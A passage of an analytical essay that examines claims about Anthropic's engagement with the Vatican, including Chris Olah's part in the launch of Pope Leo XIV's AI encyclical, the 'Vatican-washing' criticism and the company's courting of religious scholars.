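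Malik's theory is that Anthropic confesses so that nobody will think its safety claims need outside checking. But Olah said that the company's incentives made outside checking necessary, and asked for critics "who will tell the labs when we are failing". Wagman (2026) interpreted this as agreement between the Pope and Anthropic that AI companies cannot govern themselves. The speech's weakness is that it asked only for moral criticism, which a company can hear without changing what it does. Olah proposed no inspector, right of access or penalty. Amodei's proposals for compulsory testing went much further.

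### How the invitation came about

Malik asked a sensible question about the Vatican: "So why go?" Part of the answer appeared in September in a long article by Elizabeth Dias of the New York Times, which The Salt Lake Tribune reprinted as *Religious scholars met with Anthropic. What they heard stunned them* (2026). Dias interviewed Olah and 20 religious and philosophical thinkers who had dealt with Anthropic.

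Olah had begun approaching religious thinkers of several faiths in the autumn of 2025. Anthropic then flew dozens of scholars in for private meetings, and many had to sign agreements not to reveal its unpublished research. The company wanted advice on teaching its models to behave well, and it wanted to raise the possibility that they were conscious. Mois Navon, an Orthodox rabbi and former computer engineer, listened to Anthropic's staff talk about Claude over an expensive dinner in April and realised, "They're relating to it like a conscious being."

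The Vatican approached Anthropic first about the launch. Hale (2026), in *NYT: Anthropic Nearly Walked Out on Pope Leo XIV's AI Encyclical*, relays the article's account that officials thought the company was putting ethics first and that Cardinal Michael Czerny invited Amodei. Amodei declined, and Olah went instead. Declining was a strange choice if Amodei wanted moral endorsements, although the company got most of the benefit by sending Olah.

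Olah nearly didn't go either. A few days before the event he read an advance copy, was alarmed by what it said about consciousness, and proposed pulling out. Paragraph 99 states that AI systems "do not feel joy or pain" and have no moral conscience. Two participants said that he and his team also privately urged the Pope's advisers to take machine consciousness seriously. The text didn't change, but he decided to support the launch because he felt a responsibility to voice his concerns, according to The Catholic Herald's *Anthropic co-founder nearly pulled out of Magnifica Humanitas launch* (2026).

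Anthropic's people seem to have cared about what the Church taught, since a company that only wanted to be seen with the Pope would have had no reason to walk away over paragraph 99. Some Catholics found this interest in Church teaching more presumptuous than a publicity visit would have been. Hale doesn't doubt Olah's good faith or the value of talking to him, but he objects that no company or billionaire "gets to edit" the Church's doctrine.

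The same events are also Malik's best example of controlled revelation outside the Glasswing figures. The public saw a harmonious occasion on 25 May. It didn't learn for four months that Olah, the guest from Anthropic, had considered staying away, or that Anthropic had been courting religious scholars under confidentiality agreements while he called for outsiders who would speak freely. Olah did hint at the disagreement on stage when he talked about joy and grief inside the models, but only someone who had read paragraph 99 closely would have noticed.

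The Catholic Herald reports that Olah was interested in whether having an AI imitate the sacrament of confession might change how it understood itself. By coincidence, Malik had used the phrase "confessional cosplay" as a figure of speech.

### What the encyclical says

Malik says Anthropic received a blessing. Leo thanked Olah by name for coming, but neither his speech nor his encyclical reads like an endorsement of an AI company. He told the audience that "artificial intelligence needs to be disarmed," said he had chosen the strong word deliberately, and compared the task with the Church's long campaign against nuclear weapons.

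In the encyclical, Leo objects to the concentration of power over AI and wants the technology to serve "a universal human family, with shared rights and duties". OSV News quotes passages in which he says a business model that thrives on human weakness treats people as means, and that a person can end up as "a cog in a machine or a commodity". He doesn't single out Anthropic, but a company that investors had just valued at $965 billion is a fairly obvious example of concentrated power.

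Malik argues that a papal blessing is "a story about the asker, not a check on the asker's behavior", and cites the Crusades and the Inquisition. These are poor examples, because popes launched the First Crusade and appointed the papal inquisitors themselves. The Fourth Crusade would have been a better example, because its members sacked Constantinople in 1204 even though Innocent III had forbidden them to attack fellow Christians.

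He was right, though, that there was no check. The encyclical has no legal force over a company in San Francisco, and Anthropic began selling Fable 5 to the public fifteen days after Leo called for AI to be disarmed.

### "Vatican-washing"

Some critics called the alliance "Vatican-washing", after greenwashing, because they thought the company was using the Church's reputation to improve its own. The cloud-computing commentator Corey Quinn, whom Willison quotes, thought getting the Pope to turn a product's technical limitations into a spiritual treatise was "the single greatest act of vendor lobbying I have ever seen".

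Quinn's joke assumes that Anthropic shaped the document, and the evidence for that is mixed. In *AIPolitics 17*, a newsletter issue subtitled "Anthropic Wrote the Papal Encyclical", Saunders finds vocabulary from Olah's research in the text but concedes that this can't support the claim that Anthropic literally wrote it. Citing Politico, Saunders adds that Meta, Google and Amazon had also been lobbying the Vatican. The Pope didn't change his position on consciousness, the one subject on which Anthropic is known to have pushed.

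The hospitality is harder to defend, because scholars who have enjoyed a company's dinners may be slower to criticise it, even if nobody asks them to be. Hale reports that Anthropic sent its April guests home with a mug, a handwritten thank-you note and an orange-bound copy of Claude's constitution. David Decosimo, a theologian at the University of North Carolina, complained that the company had bound religious leaders to secrecy "all while wining & dining them to the max".

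Anthropic also had Catholic defenders, some from before the encyclical appeared. According to National Catholic Reporter, a group of moral theologians and ethicists backed the company in its dispute with the government. The newspaper quotes one admirer who said that Anthropic had "put down those two stakes in the ground" and refused to go past them. Charles Camosy, a bioethicist at the Catholic University of America, made a broader case in October. *Silicon Valley has more pro-human allies than you think* (Camosy, 2026) grants that transhumanism, the hope of using technology to move beyond human nature, has a foothold in the industry, but says many people in the AI companies share the Church's view of humanity. Camosy had been in discussion with Olah, so he knew the people he was describing but wasn't a neutral judge of them.

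The term "Vatican-washing" leaves out that the theologians who sided with Anthropic over weapons and surveillance were reacting to something the company had done to its own detriment. Their support is less useful for judging the dinners and confidentiality agreements that followed.

### What remains of Malik's point

With the names corrected, Malik could say that Anthropic's most powerful model got its chief executive a hearing from the President's closest aide, and that one of its founders shared a platform with the Pope a week before the company filed to sell shares. Both events made the company look more serious, and the second drew worldwide media coverage. This is a reasonable point about prestige, and it holds even if nobody planned the effect. The Vatican organised the launch, and Leo had signed the encyclical ten days earlier, on an anniversary unrelated to Anthropic's finances.

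Malik's claim that "No other AI company has done both" is wrong. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, met Pope Francis at the Vatican in 2016 and Trump in the Oval Office in 2019, and Trump posted a photograph of their meeting. By October 2026, PBS News' *To make AI morally good, tech companies are turning to religion* (2026) was describing consultation with faith leaders as an industry practice and reporting experts' doubts about it.

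Malik was right about the value of a meeting with this President. When Amodei finally got a dinner with him, Curi and Caputo wrote that such an invitation was "priceless for any company" in an administration so attuned to Trump's moods and friendships. But the dinner came two days after Anthropic lost in the appeals court and three months after Malik's death.

The deeper problem is Malik's idea that the President's worldly legitimacy and the Pope's moral legitimacy add up, because in Anthropic's case they conflicted. Its refusal to drop the limits on surveillance and weapons won it friends among Catholic ethicists and probably helped earn it the reputation for ethics that got it invited to Rome, but also led Trump to call it a danger to the country. The two men disagreed about AI too. The day after the White House dinner, ABC News' *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence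 safety concerns not 'fake news'* (2026) reported that Leo wanted people to take warnings about AI going rogue seriously.
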